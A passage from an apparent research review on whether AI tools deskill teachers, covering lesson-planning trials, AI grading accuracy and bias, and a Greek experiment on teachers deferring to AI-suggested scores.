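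A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection rates without it held steady. The best doctors improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats this as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

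Together, these studies make it unlikely that a few months of using AI permanently damages experienced endoscopists' skills. It is still quite possible that doctors who alternate between working with and without AI search less carefully when it is off.

### Does AI make skills fade faster?

Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI assistants could speed up skill decay in experts and slow learning in beginners, without either group noticing. Their paper is a theoretical argument and contains no new data. When they wrote it, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

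Thinking skills fade faster than physical ones. An ordinary autopilot follows fixed rules and usually hands control back to the pilot when something unusual happens. AI assistants take over more of the thinking, such as recognising patterns and suggesting what to do, so Macnamara and colleagues expect them to cause more skill decay.

This is plausible, but it depends on what "faster" is compared with. A radiologist who reads scans with AI still looks at scans, and should lose less skill than one who stops reading them. It is an open question whether the same radiologist would lose more skill than someone using older software, and none of the studies described here compared the two.

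The evidence that people don't notice their skills declining is also weak. The claim fits the accountants very well, but their software was ordinary automation by Macnamara and colleagues' own definition. The pilots knew they no longer practised navigating by beacon. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report asking the doctors how well they thought they worked without AI.

Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*. They think deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine does a medical task completely by itself. Until then, they argue, doctors have to review each suggestion and can learn from doing so. They cite trainee radiologists who scored lung disease more accurately with AI. But the trainees had the AI's help while scoring, so their accuracy doesn't show what they had learned. The accountants also had a duty to review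 every report, and that didn't keep them in practice.

Oettl and colleagues have a stronger case when they compare AI to calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' maths skills. So a machine that does part of a task can leave people better at the rest of it. The comparison is less reassuring when the machine also does the part that takes judgement, as an AI grader does when it decides whether an argument works.

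### How much of this applies to teachers

The pilots are relevant mainly because of which skills they kept. Grading essays is nearly all thinking, and every essay makes a different argument. If the same pattern holds, teachers who delegate grading might still spot spelling mistakes at a glance long after they have become slow to see why an argument fails. But these pilots had completely stopped navigating by beacon, whereas teachers still hear students argue in class, which probably helps them keep some of their skill at judging arguments.

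A rusty teacher is also much less dangerous than a rusty pilot, so schools have less reason to check whether teachers' skills have faded. Airlines have pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, while teachers rarely face a sudden test of whether they can still grade by themselves.

The accountants' situation is the most similar to grading with AI. They had a duty to check a report that looked finished, and they had plenty of other work to do. A teacher with thirty proposed scores to review is in much the same position. However, the accountants found out about their mistakes within months, because two sets of figures had to match. A grade has no second figure to match, and two good teachers may disagree about whether work deserves a B or a C, so even a parent's complaint may not reveal that a teacher's judgement has slipped. Exam results might, but they can arrive a year or more later and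 depend on much besides one teacher's grading.

Relearning could also be harder for teachers than for the accountants. The accountants could look up the tax rules, but written grading criteria don't tell a teacher exactly how convincing an argument has to be. Teachers who had lost their sense of this would probably need to grade essays alongside someone who still had it. On the other hand, the accountants' software almost never failed, so they didn't get practice from dealing with its failures. By Bainbridge's reasoning, a less reliable AI grader might give teachers that practice.

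The Polish doctors resemble a teacher who grades some sets of essays with AI and others alone. Such a teacher might read less closely when grading alone, just as the doctors may have searched less closely on days without AI. Three months could be enough for this change, since it doesn't require forgetting anything, and it should be easier to reverse than an actual loss of skill.

Researchers could test whether using AI erodes skill more cleanly with teachers than with doctors. A doctor can't examine the same group of patients before and after getting AI, but a large group of teachers can grade the same essays. Half the teachers could grade one set before they start using AI and another afterwards, while the other half grade the two sets in the opposite order. A panel of experienced graders would first have to agree on a range of acceptable scores for each essay, because no objective test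 can establish the correct grade. The teachers should grade one set while they are still using AI for other work and another as soon as they have stopped, before they get back into practice. A third set a few months later would show whether any loss had lasted.

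## Trials of AI for lesson preparation

Researchers have tested in schools whether AI saves teachers time, so there is no need to infer this from studies of pilots or accountants. Some of the trials also checked whether the lessons got worse, and one in Turkey also followed the students. The results mainly concern the first two steps of the argument about lost expertise, which are that AI does part of the work faster and that teachers then practise that part less.

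### How much time teachers save

Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, followed 259 science teachers at 68 English secondary schools for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. They asked teachers in half the schools, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT when preparing lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, and gave them an online guide to it. They asked the others to avoid generative AI. All the teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary. In the last five weeks, those with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes the others spent.

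The teachers saved this much even though they typically used ChatGPT for only about a third of these lessons, Poet and Aston's *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* reports, and then tended to use it for one or two activities, such as a quiz. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, that third would take about 27 of the 81.5 minutes, so teachers would have had to stop preparing those lessons almost completely to save this much. More likely, they used ChatGPT for the lessons that needed the most work, since many science departments already have slides for the rest. The teachers also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced what they wrote in their diaries.

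A panel of science teachers who didn't know the purpose of the trial ranked samples of the lesson materials, and the rankings showed no difference in quality between the groups. This is only weak reassurance. NFER, the research organisation that ran the trial, says in *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation* that teachers sent in fewer materials than expected and probably chose their best ones.

The teachers in that trial used ChatGPT 3.5, which was free but already dated. A newer trial tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, and the teacher then refines the plan. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded both trials, reports in *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* that 464 primary teachers in 108 schools took part in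 autumn 2025. Teachers with Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the others, and their materials were no worse.

Teachers used Aila even less than the science teachers had used ChatGPT. According to the foundation's project page, *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?*, they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and their use fell as the trial went on. *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) attributes the whole saving to those lessons. For a teacher with an assumed 25 lessons a week, that means fewer than two lessons with Aila and nearly half an hour saved on each, which is believable if the teacher would otherwise have planned them from scratch. The comparison teachers could use any other AI tool, so the trial doesn't show how much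 time Aila saves compared with using no AI.

### Which practice disappears

If an experienced teacher gets Aila's help with 7% of lessons, those lessons may be a large share of the planning practice the teacher still gets. Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which experienced teachers seldom do because they can adapt what they taught last year.

New teachers plan from scratch far more often than experienced ones, and they gained the most from Aila. In both trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject also tended to save more time. These teachers probably have the most to learn from planning, and Poet and Aston add that checking AI output may be more work for such teachers. A chemistry specialist can see at once that a quiz question about bonding has two right answers, while a biologist covering the class might have to look it up.

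The Education Endowment Foundation says some tools may encourage teachers to hand over all the thinking in lesson planning, which could affect their expertise. The trial didn't measure this effect. Many teachers adapted Aila's plans before using them, and fewer than one in five felt that Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. Ten weeks of such light use is unlikely to have made anyone much worse at planning.

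### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a June 2026 draft by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, describes an experiment that gave AI to teachers in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. Unlike the two English trials, the experiment measured what happened to the students. Sungu had also worked on the Turkish trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave students a chatbot for maths practice.

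The researchers randomly assigned teachers either to get an AI teaching assistant or to carry on as usual. Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that the tool was based on ChatGPT and customised to Turkey's national curriculum, and that the experiment ran for ten weeks in spring 2025. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner adds in *Efficient ≠ Good* that the tool used GPT-4o and that the analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools. Some of the teachers with the tool also got weekly reminders showing how much they had used it.

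Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important than other students did. Their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower. The effect is small, but the tool was supposed to help, and a small loss of interest across a whole school could matter if it lasts.

The students' exam results didn't change on average. The exams were standardised and external, so the teachers couldn't have influenced the results by grading more strictly or generously. Among students of lower-performing teachers, however, exam results fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained slightly.

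Motivation fell more among teachers who were already heavy users of AI. This is surprising because experience with AI might help teachers use it well, and because heavy users in the comparison group could keep using other AI tools, which should have narrowed the difference between the groups. Perhaps the tool led teachers who already relied on AI to rely on it even more, but the trial can't confirm this.

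### Who gains and who pays

Sungu and colleagues see a principal-agent problem in these results. This problem arises when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different interests and can't be fully monitored. For example, a homeowner wants a roof that lasts thirty years, but the roofer wants to finish by Friday. Similarly, a teacher who uses AI to write a worksheet saves an hour, but the students bear any loss if the worksheet is duller. They didn't choose the tool and may not know the teacher used it.

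Kirschner's account of the chat records supports part of this reading. About two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the tool were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Far fewer were about students' misconceptions or how to adapt work for different students. The median conversation contained two prompts from the teacher. This looks like delegation, in which teachers hand a task to AI and use the result with little or no revision. But the chat records don't prove it, because a teacher could copy a worksheet into a document after two prompts and spend half an hour rewriting it there.

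If teachers knew that the materials were worse and used them anyway, the problem is incentives, and schools would have to change what teachers gain or lose by preparing carefully. If they thought the materials were good, the problem is at least partly a lack of information, and showing them the results might be enough. On average, the teachers' beliefs about whether AI helps or harms learning didn't change during the trial, but those who had used AI more beforehand became more pessimistic, and those who had used it less became more optimistic.

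Sungu and colleagues suggest that teachers are at first amazed by how quickly AI responds and only later notice its unintended effects. That would fit both changes. But heavy users may also have started with higher hopes, and the two groups could then have moved towards the same middling view. Either way, many teachers probably didn't realise that their students were losing interest, so incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

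Sungu describes a further difficulty in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a version of Barshay's column. When Sungu uses AI to build games and polls for university classes, the first output looks great, but the examples and numbers turn out not to make sense, and fixing them takes as much time as AI had saved. If this is typical, teachers can save time only by accepting lower quality. The English trials suggest that this isn't always so, since teachers there saved time without any measured loss of quality.

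These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the English panel judged materials on paper, while the Turkish students judged whole courses. Sungu suspects that teachers who use AI-generated material lose their personal voice. A panel could easily give full marks to a worksheet on forces that left out the teacher's running joke about the school bus, even if the joke had kept the class listening.

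### What the Turkish trial leaves open

The comparison teachers were also free to use AI. Sungu thinks the findings may therefore understate the risk, because some harm from AI would have occurred in both groups. That is right if AI-generated materials are harmful in general. But the trial compared one particular tool with whatever the teachers would have chosen for themselves. If that tool was worse than ordinary ChatGPT, the trial would make AI look more harmful than it is.

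Nobody observed the lessons or analysed the materials, so the loss of personal voice is a guess. The explanations may instead have been harder to follow, or the teachers may have set more homework because it had become easy to produce.

The finding about weaker teachers calls for particular caution. The researchers identified them by their students' earlier marks, so some may have been good teachers with struggling classes. If so, AI-generated materials might do more harm to struggling students, whoever teaches them. Kirschner also mentions that the exams had ceiling effects, meaning many students scored near the top and had little room to improve. If these students were mostly in the stronger teachers' classes, the exams could have missed changes in those classes. Kirschner's conclusion that AI widened the gap between teachers is plausible but should be tested again.

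### What AI-written lessons ask students to do

*Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what such materials may have been like. The researchers had three chatbots, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot, write lesson plans for all 53 of Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics standards. They first asked ten local history teachers what they would type, and most wrote broad requests, such as for a one-day lesson plan on a given topic. The researchers also asked the chatbots for a "highly interactive" version of each lesson. They ended up with 310 plans containing 2,230 activities.

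In *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, Trust and Maloy sorted the activities using Bloom's taxonomy, a standard scale of thinking skills that runs from remembering, understanding and applying at the lower end to analysing, evaluating and creating at the higher end. They report that 90% of the activities were at the lower end. According to Education Week (2025), only 2% asked students to evaluate anything. Just 6% of the lessons included multicultural content. Trust and Maloy call the plans boring and traditional.

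The study didn't compare these plans with ones that teachers had written, so it can't show that AI made civics lessons worse. New teachers might do no better without AI. Trust and colleagues cite research in which first-year teachers often aimed their lessons at the lowest level of thinking, and other research that found many of the lessons teachers buy online to be of low to moderate quality. Lower-level activities are also useful, because students need to know what the Senate does before they can evaluate how well it does it.

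The models date from 2024, and newer ones may write livelier plans. But even a better model's plan won't draw on last week's class argument about the town's new skate park unless the teacher mentions it. Trust and Maloy recommend longer prompts that describe the class and ask for specific kinds of thinking. To write such a prompt, the teacher has to decide what the lesson is for, which is a large part of planning it. The English science teachers rarely asked ChatGPT to revise its first answer, and the Turkish teachers' conversations were short, so the study's simple requests are probably realistic.

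### A tool that helped weaker tutors most

In Turkey, the harm was concentrated among students of weaker teachers. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite among people who tutor children in maths by online chat. They randomly gave some tutors at an American company an AI tool for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The analysis covered 783 tutors and 1,013 students, who were in grades 3 to 6 and mostly from poorer families.

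Suppose a student says that 3/4 plus 1/2 makes 4/6. The tutor presses a button, and the tool shows three suggested replies, such as a question about what the 4 in 3/4 means. The tutor can pick one, edit it, ask for new ones, switch to a different teaching strategy or ignore them all. The student never interacts with the AI directly. The researchers built the tool from recordings of experienced educators thinking aloud about how to respond to mistakes.

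Each lesson ended with a short test that students had to pass before moving on. Students whose tutors had access to the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic, and the gain was as much as 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool also asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, while Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher for a coaching programme.

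The researchers had planned to measure results on a standardised test at the end of the year. They switched to the lesson tests because students moved between tutors with and without the tool, so their exposure to it was less consistent than expected. They roughly estimated that a full year with the tool might raise standardised test scores by only 0.024 SD. Tutors also pressed the button only about once per session, with a little over 2,000 clicks in 2,014 sessions.

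Wang and colleagues write that the tool builds tutors' skills. It may well do so, because it gives tutors an example of a good question when they need one, and they can try it immediately. But the researchers measured the tutors only while the tool was available, so the improvement might not last without it. A further study could remove the tool from half the tutors and check whether they still asked good questions a month later.

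### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably what the AI leaves for the person to do. Tutor CoPilot is used after a student has made a mistake, and the tutor still has to read the mistake and judge which reply suits that student. The Turkish tool mostly produced materials before the lesson, so a teacher could use them without thinking about any particular student.

The incentives also differ. A teacher who generates homework with AI can stop working earlier, but a tutor has to stay for the whole session whether or not the AI helps, so asking it for a suggestion mainly improves the teaching. If Sungu and colleagues are right about the principal-agent problem, it should be much weaker for live suggestions than for generated homework.

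How much experts edit an AI's drafts may matter less than whether they read them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. An AI model trained for teaching drafted every message, and expert tutors had to approve or revise each one. They approved 76.4% of the messages with at most a character or two changed. The students still did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. So accepting most of what an AI writes isn't necessarily bad if the AI is good at the task and an expert reads the messages. However, an expert who only approves good messages may still get less practice at writing them.

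*Shiksha Copilot* (Varuvel Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an AI planning tool that 1,043 teachers used in government schools in Karnataka, India, between December 2024 and March 2025. The AI drafted lesson plans from the state's textbooks. Then 23 curators helped to produce the finished versions and checked them for accuracy and teaching quality, and teachers adapted them to their classes. The English plans were highly reliable, but those in Kannada, the local language, needed a lot of editing.

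Teachers using the tool spent less time planning and felt less stressed, and their teaching shifted towards activities. The evidence comes from usage records, interviews and surveys, so it is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial and doesn't show whether students learned more. Some of the time they saved was on paperwork, because officials require written plans as proof of preparation, much like the folders English schools used to keep for inspectors.

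The curators make it less likely that a bad plan reaches a classroom. They also take some of the thinking away from teachers, much as Taylor's planning office took decisions away from machinists. The curators presumably get very good at judging lesson plans. Teachers may get good at it too, depending on how much they change the plans, but an overworked teacher with seven subjects may not change them at all.

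Some teachers set their own limits on what they delegate to AI. In interviews in Pakistan for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, nine of 13 teachers accepted drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none would let AI draft the learning objectives. If they plan lessons the way they described, they still get practice in deciding what students should learn, which is some of the most valuable practice.

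| Study | Staff | What the AI supplied | Who checked it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | 259 science teachers | Mostly quizzes and ideas for activities | Teachers | 31% less preparation time; no clear difference in quality |
| Education Endowment Foundation | 464 primary teachers | Lesson plans and materials | Teachers | 24% less preparation time; quality no worse |
| Sungu and colleagues | 193 school teachers | Mostly notes, homework and exams | Teachers, but nobody recorded how carefully | Motivation −0.11 SD; exam results unchanged on average |
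| Wang and colleagues | 783 online tutors | Suggested replies during lessons | Tutors, before sending | Topic mastery up 4 percentage points |
| Varuvel Dennison and colleagues | 1,043 government-school teachers | Lesson plans | Curators, then teachers | Less planning time and stress; not a randomized trial |

A much larger trial in universities also suggests that it helps if teachers have to think about how to use AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they believed would best help their own students. The trial found that students learned more, as measured by supervised in-person exams, but were no more engaged or satisfied. Instructors who design a tool have to work out where students get stuck, which they could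 skip if they were given a finished one. But the instructors' tools probably differed from the Turkish one in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025) reports that AI tools in vocational education improved lecturers' experience of teaching but did not improve students' results on immediate assessments.

It doesn't automatically harm them either. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes an experiment in which some students had lessons planned entirely by ChatGPT and others had lessons planned by teachers. The two groups' final test scores didn't differ significantly. The paper concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective. That goes too far, because a study can easily miss a difference as small as the one among the weaker teachers' students in Turkey.

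### The test that is missing

All these trials measured time, the quality of teaching or materials, or students' results, in each case while staff had the AI or were free to use it. None reports testing how well teachers plan without AI after a period of using it, so the trials can't show whether anyone's planning skill has declined or whether new teachers have failed to develop it. Even the Turkish result could come entirely from weaker materials. If the schools had switched the tool off in the eleventh week, the teachers might have immediately taught as well as before.

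The test would be easy to add to a trial like Aila's. At the end, every teacher could plan one lesson without AI, and a panel could rank the lessons. This would avoid a weakness of the ChatGPT trial, in which teachers could choose to send in only their best work.

The next English trial could include such a test. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend…* describes an experiment due to run in colleges from February to May 2027. Some departments will get guidance on using Copilot, while the others carry on as usual. The researchers plan to collect diaries, surveys and lesson materials and to observe some lessons, which should help show what happens in class, a question the Turkish trial left open.

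But a few months may be too short to detect a loss of skill in experienced teachers, especially if they use AI for only a few lessons. It would be better to test teachers in their first or second year. They saved the most time with Aila, and their planning normally improves quickly, so a difference between those who use AI and those who don't should appear sooner.

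## Errors in AI grading and whether teachers catch them

A teacher can improve a dull AI lesson plan while teaching it, but an AI score goes onto the student's record as soon as the teacher approves it. The harm depends on how often the scores are wrong and how often teachers catch the errors. A teacher who reads an essay closely enough to correct its score is also still practising grading, which matters for expertise.

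### Scores pulled toward the middle

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash grade 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already graded. On average, the AI gave about 12 points out of 100 more than staff did to assignments that staff had scored below 50, and about 12 points less to those that had earned a First, the top class (70 or above). The AI's scores were closest to the staff's for work in the low 60s.

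According to the University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment*, the AI put work in the same degree class as the human grader in only 35% to 63% of cases, depending on the university. When staff scores for two assignments differed by 10 points, the AI's scores typically differed by only about 3, so AI grading would have hidden much of the difference between the weakest and strongest students.

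Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the same pattern in 50 first-year bioscience essays. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave average scores fairly close to the human ones. But the expected AI score was about 16 points higher than the human score for an essay that humans scored at 50, and about 13 points lower for one they scored at 80.

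Part of this pattern would appear even if the AI were perfect. A grader who gives an essay an unusually low 45 has probably been a little harsh, so a second grader would tend to score it higher. Both studies had only one human score for each piece of work. But this effect can't explain the whole pattern. Corsi and colleagues cite research on British psychology degrees in which the correlation between two human graders ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. If both graders spread their scores equally widely, a 10-point difference in one's scores would go with a difference of 4.7 to 9.3 points in the other's, well above the AI's 3 points.

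Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the prompt, but better instructions didn't solve the problem. Giving the models the university's full grading criteria helped none of the three and made Gemini less accurate. Telling them not to bunch their scores in the middle didn't help either. A second AI would be a poor check on the first, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been unrelated.

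### Too harsh or too generous

An AI grader's average score can be wrong, as well as the spread of its scores. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven recent models with human teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. All seven graded more harshly than the assistants. On average, GPT-6 Sol gave 48 points fewer out of 100, and Haiku 4.5 gave 6 fewer. But GPT-6 Sol's scores followed the assistants' more closely from project to project, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.46 for Haiku. A school can correct uniform harshness, but not a bad ranking, by adding points to every score. The models had no report from running the students' code, which may explain some of the harshness.

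Giving an AI examples of graded work can bring its average score close to the human average. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI scores for physics essays were about 14 points lower than human scores, and giving the AI a grading scheme barely changed this. When the AI also had sample essays to compare against, its average came within about 2 points of the human average, but its scores were clustered even more tightly than the human scores. The AI may have learned what a typical score is without getting any better at telling essays apart.

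AI can come much closer to human scores on exams. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human total scores on handwritten university exams. The AI's scores were about two-thirds of a mark too high on average. That error is small for most students, but it can change the grade of a student close to a boundary.

### When human graders disagree

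All these comparisons treat the human score as correct, although two good graders often disagree. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, addressed this with 32,534 answers that two examiners had graded separately. The answers came from practice papers for GCSEs, the national exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Fox and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical scores.

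In English, the two examiners' agreement with each other was 0.65, while the best model's average agreement with them was 0.75. In maths, the figures were 0.84 and 0.86. AI did much better here than at the British universities, perhaps because GCSE examiners follow a detailed scheme for each question. But the English result comes from only eight questions, and Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, whose practice papers supplied the answers.

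An AI can agree with two examiners more closely than they agree with each other by giving a score between theirs. Suppose one examiner gives an essay 14 out of 40 and the other gives it 20. An AI that gives it 17 is 3 points from each of them, while they are 6 points apart. Its agreement with them is the same whether or not 17 is the right score. A larger panel might have settled on 17, but it might instead have settled on 20, in which case the second examiner was exactly right and the AI was 3 points too low.

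An AI can also reach the human score for the wrong reasons. Corsi and colleagues found that the AI gave higher scores to assignments with more complex sentences, but sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with the human scores. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, Williamson (2026) argues that agreement with human scores is evidence only that an AI can predict them. For example, an AI whose scores match the examiners' might still ignore the second half of a student's answer, and the examiners would need further evidence to detect this.

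Human grading errors are also less likely to recur across a whole country. A teacher who prefers long sentences affects only a few classes, and the next year's teacher may prefer short ones. An AI system used by a thousand schools would make the same mistake in all of them. Even if its average error were the same size as a teacher's, a student whose writing it undervalues would be worse off, because changing teachers would no longer bring a different judgement.

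Consistency, like agreement, doesn't show that grades are accurate, because a grader can make the same error every time. Han and Zheng (2026) compared an AI grader with four people who had all scored the same 97 assignments. The AI was more consistent and generally more generous than the people.

### Comparing two essays at a time

No More Marking, a British assessment company, has largely avoided these problems of scale by using comparative judgement. A judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better, and the company combines thousands of these decisions into a scale, so nobody has to decide whether an essay is worth 62 or 65. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that when it first asked AI to score essays one by one, the AI made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. The AI did much better at choosing between two essays.

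The company tested this with writing by 5,251 first-year students at 44 English secondary schools. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the company's previous assessment of that age group, human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time.

These percentages come from different assessments, and they depend on which essays the judges compared. Judges can easily agree that a fluent essay is better than three muddled sentences, but two teachers might well disagree about two decent essays. The evidence also comes from the company that sells the service. Still, comparative judgement has an advantage over scoring essays one by one, because an AI that has to pick the better of two essays can't give them both the same safe, middling mark.

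Sharing the judging between AI and people might also help teachers stay in practice. No More Marking, which has judges choose the better of two essays, recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and people the other 10%. The company says this is enough for people to see every piece of writing twice, while under ordinary grading usually only one person reads it. But the two people who see a student's essay may not include the student's own teacher. Choosing the better essay also takes less diagnosis than working out what is wrong with the weaker one, so a teacher could become very good at choosing and still have little idea what to teach the student who wrote it.

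### Bias between groups of students

An AI grader could be accurate on average and still be unfair to some groups. Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o score essays and guess each writer's race or ethnicity. The model was better at guessing ethnicity than at predicting the essay's score. The gap between the AI's scores and the human scores also varied by group. Johnson and Zhang concluded that the features the AI used to guess a writer's ethnicity were connected to the unfair scores, but they couldn't identify those features.

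Removing names from essays may therefore not be enough to prevent bias. A teacher who doesn't know the writer might guess from a few turns of phrase that English isn't their first language, and an AI can probably do the same. The preference for complex sentences that Corsi and colleagues found could produce a similar bias even if the AI inferred nothing about the writer. For example, a student who learned English two years ago may understand the causes of a war well but explain them in short sentences.

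However, a gap between AI and human scores that differs by group doesn't show whether the AI or the human graders are biased. If teachers underrate one group's essays and the AI doesn't, the AI will look too generous to that group. To settle this, researchers would need a better benchmark than one teacher's score, such as scores agreed by a panel that had set out to ignore style. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and current models may not be biased to the same degree.

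### Would teachers correct a wrong score?

These errors would matter little if teachers reliably corrected them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,339 teachers in Greece with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw one student's five-part exercise in a subject close to their own, along with a list showing which parts the student had got right. The researchers had deliberately given the exercise an incorrect score of 5 out of 10.

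Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh. Others saw work with one right answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the score came from an AI grading system or from a colleague. Each teacher then gave the score they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far that was from the fair score.

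| Suggested score | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 when 8 was fair | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient: 5 when 2 was fair | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the score was harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair score if they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made this gap 22% larger, a figure based on their adjusted estimate of 0.302 (0.300 in their table). The raw averages differ by only 0.200, which would make the gap about 14% larger.

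The adjusted estimate accounts for differences between the teachers, such as age, education, subject and county. Since the researchers assigned the labels at random, it is a little surprising that adjustment increased the estimate by half. Accounting for only subject and county gave an estimate of 0.264. The confidence interval around the adjusted estimate includes the raw difference, so the two are compatible. It seems safe to conclude that the AI label had an effect, but 22% may be too high.

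Either figure is small on a 10-point scale. If nearly all the teachers who missed the fair score erred toward the suggested 5, the average score was about 6.6 among teachers who thought a colleague had scored the work and about 6.4 among those who thought an AI had. Both averages are well below 8, although the teachers could see that four of the five answers were right. So the teachers seem to have deferred a good deal to the existing score, and slightly more when they thought it came from an AI.

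Every teacher saw a suggested score, so the experiment can't show what they would have given without one. Some may also have had reasons to disagree with the fair score. For example, a teacher might give 4 out of 10 to a student with one right answer because the other attempts were sensible. The comparison between labels is more reliable because teachers who would disagree with the fair score should be equally common in both groups.

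When the score was lenient, the label made no clear difference. The confidence interval includes effects as large as the one for harsh scores, in either direction, so teachers may still have treated the two sources differently. When Goulas and colleagues analyzed all the teachers together, they found that the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores. But teachers were no better at correcting lenient scores overall, since their average gap was larger for those scores whichever label they saw.

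### Who deferred most

The AI label clearly affected teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues found little or no effect among older teachers, science and maths teachers and those less confident with technology. They acknowledge that some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results give schools no reason to assume that their keenest users of AI will be the best at checking it. Long experience didn't clearly protect teachers from the label's effect either.

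A low opinion of AI didn't ensure that teachers corrected its errors either. On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers' average view of whether AI can grade fairly was almost 0, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.0. They also rated the supposed AI grader as less able than the supposed colleague, yet as a group they let more of the AI's harsh error stand. These are averages, so the most sceptical teachers may have been the ones who corrected it. But a school can't rely on teachers to catch AI's mistakes just because they generally distrust it.

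Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted the AI more because its harshness made it seem competent. People do sometimes think harsh critics are more intelligent. However, this explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI below the colleague even when the score was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own scores, so some may have rated the grader to fit the scores they had chosen. Teachers may instead have felt less sure of themselves when contradicting a machine, or cared less about contradicting one.

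Teachers might correct AI errors more or less often in real grading than they did in the experiment. The experiment gave them a list of right and wrong answers, so they only had to act on the error. In a real essay, they would first have to notice the weak argument. But the whole survey took about seven minutes, no real student would get the score, and the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. A teacher who has to explain a score to a disappointed student might check it more carefully.

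If the result does carry over, it would hurt strong students. AI underrated the British universities' best work the most, and some of the newest models grade harshly in general. Teachers in the experiment also corrected harsh scores less when they came from an AI. If an AI gave a 60 to a student who deserved a First, the teacher might think it generous to raise the score to 65, which is still below a First.

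### Teaching assistants who kept reading

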